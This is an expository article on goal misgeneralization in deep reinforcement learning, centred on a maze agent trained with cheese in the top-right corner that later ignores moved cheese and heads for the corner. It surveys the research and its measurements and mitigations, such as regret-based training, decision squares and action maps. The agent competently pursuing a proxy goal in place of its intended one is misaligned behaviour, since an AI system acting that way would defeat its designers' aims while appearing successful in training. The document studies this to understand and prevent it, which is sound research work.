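# Maze-solving agents that head for the corner instead of the cheese

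## The maze, the agent and what counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-right corner of every training maze, and the agent learned to find it nearly every time. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse still navigated unfamiliar mazes easily, but it ignored the cheese and went to the empty corner.

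The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. As it acts, it occasionally receives a reward, a number that its designers use to mark success. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible move based on what the agent currently sees. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make moves more probable if they led to more reward than expected. Those numbers stay fixed once training stops, so the agent doesn't learn from missing the cheese in a test maze.

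Reward shapes a policy but does not become part of it. Any rule that leads the agent to the cheese in training earns full reward there, even if the rule has nothing to do with cheese.

### The game

The maze belongs to Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. Each maze is a square grid of between 3×3 and 25×25 smaller squares, each either corridor or wall. The game builds it with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts from isolated cells and removes the walls between them in random order, skipping any wall whose removal would join cells that are already connected. The finished maze has no loops or sealed-off pockets, so exactly one shortest path joins any two corridor squares, and a mouse at a fork has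 one right way to go for any given destination.

Small mazes sit in the middle of the same 25×25 grid, with solid wall filling the rest. A 3×3 maze has eleven squares of wall on each side, so its top-right corner is near the centre of the grid. The corner of a full-sized maze is at the grid's edge. Because the corner's position on the screen varies with the size of the maze, a policy that reliably reaches it has to use the walls to detect where the maze ends.

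The mouse always starts at the bottom left. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. (All Procgen games share the same 15 outputs, so in the maze several have the same effect, and seven do nothing.) Reaching the cheese earns a reward of +10 and ends the episode (a single run through one maze). Nothing else earns a reward, including reaching the corner.

The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so a mouse heading for the corner will appear to succeed if the cheese lies on its route. An observer can tell cheese-seeking from corner-seeking only where the two routes diverge, and the later measurements concentrate on mazes where they do.

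### The agent

The agent receives the entire maze from above as a 64×64-pixel colour image, in which each square is about two and a half pixels wide. It has no memory, because Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent part of the network design they borrowed and gave the network one image at a time instead of a stack of recent ones. The agent therefore chooses each move from the current image alone and cannot carry over an intention from earlier steps. Within an episode, only the mouse's position changes in the image. If the mouse seems to change its mind halfway through a maze, the cause must be either its new position or chance, since the agent samples each move from the probabilities its policy produces.

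The network has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and does the same calculation at every position, so a filter that responds to a patch of yellow will respond to it anywhere in the image. Each number in the output depends only on a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, but the area of the original image that affects it grows with each layer. The layers form three blocks of five, and each block halves the resolution of the grid. About halfway through the network, the image is represented by 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. Fully connected layers combine information from the whole scene only after the last block. They feed two outputs, the probability of each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

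The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method. In each round, the current policy plays for a while, then PPO compares the rewards that followed each move with the network's own estimate and makes the moves that turned out better more likely. A limit removes the incentive to change any move's probability by more than about a fifth in one round, which keeps a single lucky batch from ruining the policy. A small bonus for variety keeps the policy from settling too early on one move.

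Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes, which took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents trained on a few hundred Procgen levels do much worse on new ones, and that closing the gap can take as many as 10,000 levels. The mouse trained on ten times that many, so it has learned to solve mazes, and memorized routes are an unlikely explanation for its trip to the corner.

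PPO also discounts reward, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which uses a simplified version of the maze, gives the return for reaching the cheese after *T* steps as γ^(*T*−1), where γ is the discount factor. With a reward of 10 and the factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, cheese 20 steps away is worth 9.8 and cheese 200 steps away is worth 8.2. The discount favours short routes, but distant cheese keeps most of its value, and an agent that maximized discounted reward would never pass up reachable cheese for an empty corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese, through the walls, should make no difference to such an agent, because the discount depends only on the number of steps.

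### Competent, but at the wrong thing

Langosco and colleagues call behavior like the mouse's goal misgeneralization. In situations unlike its training, the agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. They contrast this with a capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible. It might get stuck, for example, or wander at random because it had only memorized one route. They argue that misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skill to pursue the wrong goal, while one that has lost its abilities can only cause accidents through incompetence. Misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward, since the maze's reward was exactly what its designers intended and was given only for reaching the cheese.

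The corner was a proxy, a feature that coincided with reward in training but might not coincide with it later. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the maze game for their own experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A maze with cheese on the corner square is non-distinguishing because the best route to the corner is the best route to the cheese. No amount of training on such mazes gives a signal against heading for the corner.

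The word "pursues" needs a precise meaning, because people also say that water seeks its own level without believing that water has a goal. Langosco and colleagues use a distinction from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). We can describe a system as a device, by listing what it does in response to each input, or as an agent, by naming a goal and supposing that the system acts to reach it. The device description is better for a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions fit it about equally simply. A neural network that plays Go is complicated to describe as a device, because the description would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but the goal of winning at Go summarizes its play in a few words.

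The formal test turns this into a comparison of probabilities. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of where the mouse went and what it did. Let *R* stand for a possible goal and *d* for a possible device, meaning a policy that nobody has optimized for anything, and let η be the weight that each of them gets in advance. A policy then shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test is low and if, on average over its trajectories,

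$$\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left side is the probability of the trajectory if some goal-seeker produced it, without assuming which goal it had, and the right side is the probability if some device did. When the left side is larger, Bayes' rule can also rank the goals by how well each fits the trajectory and identify the one the agent appears to have.

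Langosco and colleagues computed these sums only for a simple gridworld, a board of 20×20 squares with walls and four possible moves. They did not compute them for the maze agents. Nor did a trained network produce the gridworld trajectories; the researchers generated them by rule to imitate four cases:

| Imitated case | How the trajectory runs | Probability that it comes from an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
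| Training | Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual place, though the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps, unless it stumbles on the one familiar route | 0.07 |
| Robust success | Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The formula sorts these cases as its designers hoped, but they built the cases to be clear. The devices were also weak competition, because they could react only to the type of square directly in front of them, which makes short routes across a board hard to imitate. A wider range of devices would presumably have competed better. It could include one that simply prefers corridors leading up or to the right, which could reasonably describe a mouse that ends up in the top-right corner.

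Langosco and colleagues write that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is generally hard to choose sensible prior weights for the goals. They therefore argue informally that the maze agent misgeneralizes. It solves new mazes, it goes to the corner, and the behaviour recurs when they repeat the training from different random starting points. They grant that some other goal might fit the same behaviour, and require only that a plausible proxy exist. The evidence seems enough to rule out incompetence, but it doesn't establish that the network contains anything like a goal.

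Later work has produced more practical measures. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in 8×8 mazes. Each training maze held a single object, so the agents never had to choose between objects. They then put two objects in a maze, ran the agent 100 times, and counted how often it reached each one first. If an agent's choices are coherent, one score per object should predict them all. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the others. The method needs no list of devices, and it allows for preferences that vary in strength.

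### The fixed-corner agent and the 5×5 agent

Langosco and colleagues trained the same design repeatedly, varying where the cheese could appear. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes 15 of the resulting networks, numbered *n* = 1 to *n* = 15. While network *n* was being trained, the cheese appeared only on open squares in the top-right *n*×*n* block of each maze, which is that network's training region. The game, architecture, reward and length of training were the same for every network.

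Two of these networks matter most, and they are easy to confuse. The fixed-corner agent (*n* = 1), described at the start, was trained with the cheese always on the top-right square and ignores cheese that has moved. The 5×5 agent (*n* = 5) was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 block. Mini and colleagues studied this second agent's choices and internal workings most closely. They did not train it themselves, but chose it because it misgeneralizes and because its network is large enough to be challenging to understand. When the cheese lies outside its training region, the 5×5 agent often goes to it. In other mazes it leaves the cheese and heads for the top right, and in a few it reaches neither.

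The fixed-corner agent could have earned every reward without responding to the cheese. The 5×5 agent could not, because a mouse heading for the exact corner square would miss any cheese down a side branch of the block. So its policy had to respond to the cheese, at least over the last few squares, to succeed nearly every time. In a large maze, though, most of the route from the bottom left is the same whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner, so reward gave no basis for distinguishing the two goals over that stretch. In mazes of 5×5 squares or smaller, the training region covers the whole maze, so the cheese could appear even close to the start.

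The 5×5 agent also fits the formal definition less clearly. The definition requires low reward but sets no threshold, and this agent collects the reward in many of the mazes where the fixed-corner agent would not. Orseau and colleagues had allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals midway, but in the gridworld Langosco and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps one destination for a whole trajectory. If an agent goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next, "the wrong goal" describes at most its behavior in the second maze.

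## How the placing of cheese in training shapes where the agent goes

In September 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a navigation task to deliberately produce goal misgeneralization, with location acting as a proxy for the real goal. Langosco and colleagues took up the idea using Procgen's maze game. The standard game already puts the cheese at a random spot, so they only had to change where it appeared in the training mazes. The walls, graphics and reward stayed the same, and the agent saw no test mazes while it was learning. The fixed-corner agent's habit of passing up cheese for an empty corner therefore comes from where the cheese was during training.

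In all of the fixed-corner agent's training mazes, the best route to the cheese was also the best route to the corner, so every reward favoured corner-seeking as much as cheese-seeking. The training curve, which plots average reward as training proceeds, therefore can't be used to tell which behaviour the agent has learned. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) repeated the experiment with training regions of up to 10×10 squares. All the agents ended with an average reward of 10 on the training mazes, the highest possible score, but some did better than others when the cheese could be anywhere.

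### Why a location may be easier to learn

Training permits corner-seeking because it earns the same reward as cheese-seeking. When several rules earn the same reward, which one the network learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to learn some rules more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn than the true goal if it relies on simpler features or on features that suit the network better, or if it earns reward more often.

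"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests frequent payoff as one explanation for its result in Keys and Chests, a game where the mouse needs keys to open chests and only the chests carry a reward. The agent was trained with twice as many chests as keys, then tested with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In the corner maze, however, the mouse reaches the corner no more often than the cheese during training. Frequency could matter there only if the network learned something more gradual, such as making progress up and to the right.

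Simplicity is a more plausible explanation. A full-sized maze has more than 300 open squares, and a cheese-seeking policy must be able to reach any of them, while a corner-seeking policy needs to reach only one. Also, if the cheese is always in the same corner during training, even a network that registers the cheese gets no practice reaching it elsewhere, such as at the bottom right.

Nait El Barj and Sautory add that the cheese may not stand out. It covers about 6 of the image's 4,096 pixels, while the walls marking the corner fill much of the picture. They also suggest that the agent can readily access its position as coordinates, but this seems inconsistent with the agent receiving only an image.

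In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents received grids of zeros and ones instead of a picture, with one grid each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so the cheese was as easy to detect as the mouse. Agents that trained with the cheese in the corner still became corner-seekers, so poor visibility can't fully explain the behavior. In a second environment the proxy was a dish, and in most training mazes the cheese sat on it. When the dish had a single grid, like the cheese, even ordinary training was fairly robust. When the agent received several identical copies of the dish's grid, ordinary training became considerably more likely to produce a dish-seeker, so a proxy's prominence can evidently affect which goal an agent learns, at least when both goals are objects.

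Which features a network favours also seems to depend on details of the setup. In another version of the Procgen maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour over shape, going to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the line blocked the way. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents usually favoured shape over colour, though both teams used convolutional networks and PPO. The agent's preference for the corner over the cheese may also be specific to its setup, so location may not outweigh appearance in others.

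The maze agent may have learned to move in a particular direction rather than to seek the corner, as an agent did in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. Langosco and colleagues trained that agent on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. They then compared the network's two outputs, its choice of moves and its estimate of the reward still to come. The estimate was highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the spot where its reward estimate was highest. Its moves had become tied to a direction, even though its reward estimate was tied to a place.

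### Widening the training region

Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear in training, to see how much variety would stop agents from heading for the corner. (They give the sizes as 1 to 16, while Mini and colleagues describe only 15 networks.) Agents trained with larger regions earned more reward in test mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner is an imperfect guide to the cheese in any region larger than one square.

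Test reward is an imprecise measure of whether an agent seeks cheese, since an agent heading for the corner also collects any cheese on its way. Mini and colleagues looked more directly at the agents' choices and found that the *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block. The agents with larger training regions sometimes did, but even the 15×15 agent was less likely, other things being equal, to reach cheese farther from the corner. That agent had the most varied training of the 15, yet its training region covers only 225 of the 625 squares in a full-sized maze, so it had never found cheese near the left or bottom edge of a large maze.

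Heading for the top right served the 5×5 agent well in training because it always brought the mouse close to the cheese, even when the cheese wasn't on the exact corner square. In a large maze, the 5×5 block has roughly 15 open squares, so the cheese was on the corner square in only about one such maze in 15.

Peli, who did the behavioural statistics for Mini and colleagues, describes how narrow the 5×5 agent's experience of cheese-seeking was. The relevant place is the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner part. In training it almost always lay inside the 5×5 block. The moves that earned reward specifically for approaching the cheese were therefore nearly all moves towards cheese that was a short way off and close to the corner. (Peli expects exceptions to be rare but had not formally checked the training mazes for them.)

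In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved and let it land anywhere in the level. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have. A few distant exceptions therefore helped a lot in CoinRun, while in the maze the agent still headed for the corner after training with many exceptions close to it. The games differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the results suggest that how far the goal moves matters as well as how often.

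Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to correct the maze agents without giving them the game's reward for distant cheese. They trained each agent for 50 million steps as usual, then ran it in mazes with the cheese placed at random and had the language model GPT-4 pick the better route in each of 1,800 pairs. They fitted a reward function to those judgements and used it for the last 25 million steps, back in the original training mazes. Test scores improved for training regions of sizes 2 to 7 and 9, most at size 4. At size 1 the method made no difference. The cheese was always in the corner of the retraining mazes, so the new reward could not distinguish heading for the cheese from heading for the corner.

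### How corner-seeking develops during training

Corner-seeking can also be a temporary stage in training. In the simplified maze of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. In a second phase, it headed firmly for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It did not go directly to the cheese until the third phase. Corner-seeking appeared even though the cheese was placed at random in most episodes.

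Between phases, the agent's regret fell sharply. Regret is the difference between the return a policy earns and the best possible return. At the same points, an estimate of the policy's complexity rose. Complexity here means, roughly, how precisely training must set the network's parameters for the policy to work as well as it does.

The paper explains this pattern by extending a result from Bayesian statistics to reinforcement learning. Imagine a learner that considers all possible settings of the network at once and updates how much weight it gives them as it gathers episodes. After *n* episodes, and leaving out smaller terms, the settings around a given policy carry a penalty of

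$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n,$$

where *G* is the policy's regret and λ its complexity. The learner concentrates on the policy with the lowest penalty. With little experience, a simple policy can win despite its high regret. Since *n* grows faster than log *n*, regret eventually outweighs complexity, and a more complicated policy with lower regret takes over. If corner-seeking is the simpler policy, the switch to cheese-seeking comes when

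$$n\,(G_{\text{corner}} - G_{\text{cheese}}) > (\lambda_{\text{cheese}} - \lambda_{\text{corner}})\log n.$$

In the original experiment, the cheese never left the corner during training. On this account, that means neither policy has any regret, so the left side stays at zero and the simpler policy remains favored however long training lasts. If the cheese leaves the corner in 1% of mazes instead of two-thirds, the left side grows about 67 times more slowly, and the learner needs more than 67 times as much experience before it switches. These figures describe an idealization, because real training adjusts a single network step by step. But the phases in the simplified maze are evidence that real training can follow the same general course.

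Abdel Sadek and colleagues got results compatible with this when they prolonged training in the maze with the dish. When they placed the dish and the cheese independently in 0.1% of mazes, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers as it continued past 200 million steps. At lower percentages, longer training had diminishing returns, and 1.5 billion steps did not achieve what most of their alternative methods had achieved in 200 million.

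An early habit may also interfere with a later one. Brown and Young trained agents to fetch one kind of object and then, for another 3 million steps, a different kind. Preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more strongly, and they valued the second object's new feature much less than agents did when the objects shared nothing. Corner-seeking might similarly interfere with cheese-seeking if it already earns most of the reward by the time the network starts to respond to cheese. But Brown and Young's agents learned about objects, in separate stages, so applying their finding to a corner within a single training run is an extrapolation.

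### Average return and worst-case regret

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a range of training mixtures, combining mazes that have the cheese in the corner with mazes where it can be anywhere. In their "cheese in the corner" environment, the corner is at the top left of a 13×13 grid. Each remaining square is a wall with a probability of 25%, and the mouse starts at a random spot. The cheese is at a random location in a share α of the training mazes and in the corner in the rest.

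Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training mazes. Suppose α is 1%, and a policy that always goes to the corner earns nothing in that 1% of mazes but everything available in the other 99%. If the best possible score is the same in both kinds of maze, this policy earns 99% of the best average return. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops at any policy within 1% of the best return, it can end with this one.

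Worst-case regret gives a very different verdict. Writing *V*(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in maze θ, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The alternative objective, minimax expected regret, is to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. In a maze where the corner-only policy earns nothing, its regret is everything it could have earned. That regret counts in full however rare such mazes are, because the objective depends only on the worst case. Training can be seen as a contest in which an adversary chooses the mazes where the agent falls furthest short, and the agent learns to reduce that shortfall.

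Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each objective, allowing training to miss its target by up to ε. They call a maze *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than *C* below the best possible in that maze. Let α be the proportion of *C*-distinguishing mazes in training and β the proportion after deployment, and assume all the remaining mazes are non-distinguishing.

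For average return, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem applies whenever α ≤ ε. In these cases, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and falls short of the best true return there by more than β*C*. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore at most ε. Whether training finds such a policy depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't address.

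For minimax regret, every policy within ε of the target also comes within ε of the best return after deployment, whatever mixture of the possible mazes it meets. The agent sees the whole maze, so in principle a single policy could play every maze perfectly, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy with regret of at most ε in its worst maze therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze. If part of the maze were hidden, no policy might be able to play every maze perfectly, and the guarantee would be weaker. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return for every possible mixture of mazes must come within ε of the minimax target.

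The theorem's guarantee assumes that designers can train the agent in mazes that separate the cheese from the corner, once they have identified them, and that the reward there still corresponds to the true goal. Both conditions are easy to meet in the maze setting. The theorem would not help a designer who could only produce mazes with cheese in the corner.

### How regret-based training performed

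No training method can check every maze to find the worst one, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that approximate this search. Their baseline was domain randomization, the standard practice of drawing new mazes from a fixed mixture. They compared it with robust prioritized level replay (PLR), which keeps a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret. PLR alternates between trying out new mazes for the store and training the agent on mazes already in it. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes variants of stored mazes by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of a useful maze only after it had found one by other means.

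Estimating regret requires an estimate of the best score the agent could have achieved. One estimate used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the same maze. The other used an exact calculation of the shortest path, an option that designers of a realistic task would seldom have. The researchers ran each combination with α at 0, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%, then tested the agents on mazes with randomly placed cheese.

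In the corner maze, domain randomization produced corner-seekers until α reached about 10%. The agents still did well when the cheese was in the corner, and they reliably went to the corner when it wasn't, so they had not simply failed to learn. They had also seen many exceptions, since the training settings imply about 1.5 million mazes per run, and at α = 1% roughly 15,000 of those would have had the cheese placed at random.

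All the regret-based methods produced cheese-seekers when 1% of the mazes in the original mixture had cheese away from the corner, and some did so at lower shares. While the agent ignores the cheese, these mazes have high regret, so they stay in the store and the agent trains on them far more often than it would with the original mixture. Each run took about 80 minutes of computing time instead of 40, because the methods have to try out mazes before choosing which to use.

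The results varied across the three environments:

| Environment | Proxy | Share of distinguishing mazes at which ordinary training succeeded | Regret-based methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Going to the top-left corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Going to the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares than ordinary training |
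| Keys and chests | Collecting keys | About 10% | Better than ordinary training with exact regret; ACCEL did worse with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination. It avoided the proxy in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing maze in 100,000. Every other combination learned the proxy below some share, although the theorem guarantees success at any share, and PLR with estimated regret was the least robust overall. The methods fell short of this guarantee because they could only keep or copy distinguishing mazes that had already appeared by chance. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese to any square, it avoided the proxy even at a share of zero (α = 0).

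The failure in Keys and Chests came from the regret estimates. In mazes with many keys and few chests, an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, so its best score so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible score. The regret estimates are then too low in the mazes that training should select. ACCEL's extra flexibility seems to have made this worse by giving the misleading estimates more influence over the choice of mazes.

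Agents that did well on average could also do poorly at some cheese positions. The researchers tested agents on 122 cheese positions in one wall layout of the corner maze. Higher values of α and more advanced methods increased the number of positions where the agent did well, but some agents still did poorly at some of them.

Focusing on difficult mazes is not enough by itself. In another experiment, the adversary picked the mazes with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. It filled about 80% of its store with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These mazes have the lowest possible return but no regret, since no policy could do better in them. The agents trained this way did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner.

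Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied how far from the corner the cheese could be, as Langosco and colleagues had done. They put the cheese somewhere in a block around the corner in a share α of mazes, and in the corner itself in the rest. Domain randomization scored poorly at every block size, even when the block covered the whole maze. The regret-based methods presented the off-corner mazes more often, and in some cases this was enough to produce agents that looked for cheese across the whole maze.

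## Measuring the choice between cheese and corner

Mini and colleagues first watched videos of the 5×5 agent. The mouse tended to head somewhere near the top right, and sometimes it went to the cheese. That impression is hard to test, because two runs through the same maze can differ and some mazes don't force the mouse to choose. The researchers used decision squares to pick out the mazes where the mouse's route reveals a choice. They used action maps to see what the policy would do anywhere in a maze, including places the mouse didn't reach in a particular run.

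### Decision squares

The path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner usually begin together. The decision square is the square where they part.

In an example maze of 7×7 squares, the mouse starts at the bottom left, and a corridor runs along the bottom row to the cheese at the bottom right. From the third square of that row, called the decision square, another corridor leads straight up to the top row and then right to the top-right corner. The rest of the maze is dead ends. The mouse makes the same two moves to reach the decision square whether it is going to the cheese or the corner. From there, it either continues right for four moves to the cheese or turns up and takes ten moves to reach the corner.

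If the cheese is on the second square of the bottom row, it lies on the way to the corner, so the maze has no decision square. Even the fixed-corner agent would reach the cheese on its first move. Including such mazes would inflate the count of cheese-seeking runs, because reaching the cheese in them is no evidence that the agent was seeking it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often these accidents happen in a simplified version of the game. They tested an agent that sought a yellow line in 5×5 mazes that also contained an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of runs on its way to the line, although it could always have gone around because the mazes had no dead ends. To allow for such accidents, they treated a score of 80% as a full preference for an object. In an ordinary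 maze, a mouse can't avoid cheese that lies on its path. Mini and colleagues dropped the mazes where the cheese was on the way.

The decision square depends only on the positions of the walls, the cheese and the corner, so anyone can find it without running the agent. Despite its name, the mouse may still turn back after taking one branch.

### Action maps

A video shows one path that the mouse happened to take. An action map, which the researchers call a vector field, shows the policy's preferred direction at every open square of a maze. To make one, they place the mouse on a square, leave everything else in the maze as it is, and run the network on the resulting image. Several of the network's outputs have the same effect (three of them move the mouse left, for example), so the researchers add up their probabilities to get one for each of the five moves. They then subtract opposite moves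 from each other,

$$x = P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left}), \qquad y = P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down}),$$

and draw an arrow on the square that extends *x* to the right and *y* upwards. They repeat this for every open square, which in a full-sized maze means running the network more than 300 times.

Because the agent has no memory, the full set of probabilities for a maze describes everything the policy can do in it, and a single run is one sample from that set.

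Mini and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a square where the policy moves right with probability 0.7, left with 0.1, up with 0.03 and down with 0.07, and stays put with 0.1. This gives *x* = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and *y* = 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04. The arrow is about 0.6 long and points to the right, tilted slightly downward.

The arrow leaves out some of what the network computed. Five probabilities that add up to 1 contain four independent numbers, and the arrow keeps only two of them, so quite different policies can produce the same arrow:

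| | Right | Left | Up | Down | Stay | Arrow (*x*, *y*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published example | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | (0.6, −0.04) |
| Invented alternative | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 | (0.6, −0.04) |

In the published example, the mouse goes back to the left one time in ten. In the alternative it never goes left, but it stays put more than a third of the time. An arrow of zero length is even more ambiguous, because it could mean that the mouse is certain to stay put or that it is equally likely to go left and right.

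This loss of information matters most at decision squares. If the cheese lies to the left and the corner to the right, a policy that gives both moves a high probability gets the same tiny arrow as one that gives both a low probability. In the 7×7 maze above, where the branches lead right and up, an even split would produce a diagonal arrow pointing at a wall. Action maps show the overall pattern in a maze, but measuring the choice at a fork requires the probabilities themselves. For 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues recorded the probabilities at each decision square of moving towards the cheese, moving towards the corner, and doing anything else, such as staying put or going back. The median probability of moving towards the cheese was 0.81.

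### The sample and the base rates

For the larger count, Mini and colleagues recorded where the mouse ended up. The game builds each maze from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same maze. They picked 10,000 different seeds at random from a range of a million and ran the agent once in each maze. They then discarded the mazes without a decision square. According to their 2023 paper, they also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 block, because they wanted to test the agent outside its training conditions and because cheese in that block is probably only a few steps from the decision square. This left 5,239 runs.

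Peli's earlier write-up gives the same total but mentions only the decision-square filter, so it isn't entirely clear which mazes the 5,239 runs include. This could affect the results, because the agent always found the cheese when the cheese was in the 5×5 block, according to a tally of 10,000 mazes with decision squares that Mini and colleagues posted in reply to a reader. If a tenth of the 5,239 mazes had the cheese there, an overall success rate of 71% would mean a rate of only about 68% in the others. The second filter would also remove every maze of 5×5 squares or smaller.

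The agent reached the cheese in 69.1% of mazes in the researchers' first analysis and 71.4% in the second, which used the 5,239 runs. Both analyses used the same trained network, so the difference must come from the selection of mazes and chance in individual runs. With 5,239 runs, chance alone could easily shift the figure by a percentage point in either direction.

In mazes where the agent must choose between the cheese and the corner, the 5×5 agent usually reaches the cheese, unlike the fixed-corner agent. It succeeded in roughly 3,740 of the 5,239 runs, much less often than in training, where its record was nearly perfect.

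The base rate is an average over a particular mix of mazes. Cheese can be near the corner in a maze of any size but far from it only in a large maze, so random sampling produces more of the nearby positions. When the researchers grouped the mazes in their tally by the cheese's position relative to the corner, in patches of 5×5 squares, the patch with the fewest mazes had only 35. A sample of only full-sized mazes could give a noticeably different rate for the same agent.

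An agent that reaches the cheese at a rate of 71.4% might have a 71.4% chance of doing so in each maze. It could also always reach the cheese in 71.4% of mazes and never in the rest. A single run per maze can't distinguish these possibilities alone. However, several features of a maze help predict whether the agent reaches the cheese, so the odds are not the same in every maze.

A mouse can also reach the cheese without having chosen it at the decision square. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who worked from the code of Langosco and colleagues, report that an episode continues for up to 500 steps if the mouse hasn't reached its goal. That leaves time for a mouse to take the corner branch, come back and find the cheese. In their simplified 5×5 mazes, an agent moving at random needed 96 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 4 for a trained agent, so random movement usually succeeded within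 the limit. It should work less well in larger mazes with dead ends, but some of the successes in the sample may still have begun with a wrong turn. Some failures may also have begun with the right turn, since a long path gives the mouse more chances to make a mistake.

### Runs that end at neither target

Mini and colleagues published action maps that show how much the agent's behaviour varies from maze to maze. They chose interesting mazes and kept them to 18×18 squares or smaller so that readers could make out the arrows. The maps are therefore good evidence that a pattern occurs, but they don't show how often it occurs.

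In the maze with seed 95,942, the arrows follow the path to the cheese even though it is in the bottom-right corner. In seed 59,195, the cheese is at the bottom left, and a mouse only three squares above it goes to the top-right corner instead. In seed 89,109, the mouse heads for the cheese only from the squares right beside it. From everywhere else, it heads for the middle of the top edge.

Such a short-range attraction is easy to see on an action map but may have no effect on an actual run, because the mouse's usual route may never reach the squares where the arrows turn. The map shows every square equally prominently, including squares the mouse would almost never visit.

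*Exploring shard-like behavior*, a follow-up from 2024, used action maps of the same agent to isolate this local effect. With all the walls and the cheese removed, the arrows pointed clearly to the upper right only near the edges and corners of the empty space. In the middle they showed no consistent direction. Adding cheese changed the arrows sharply nearby and hardly at all farther away, wherever the cheese was. This supports the impression that cheese attracts the mouse mainly from close by. The weak pull toward the corner in the middle of the space is harder to interpret, because the agent had trained only in corridors. An agent that uses walls to find its way might be lost in an open room and still head reliably for the corner in a normal maze.

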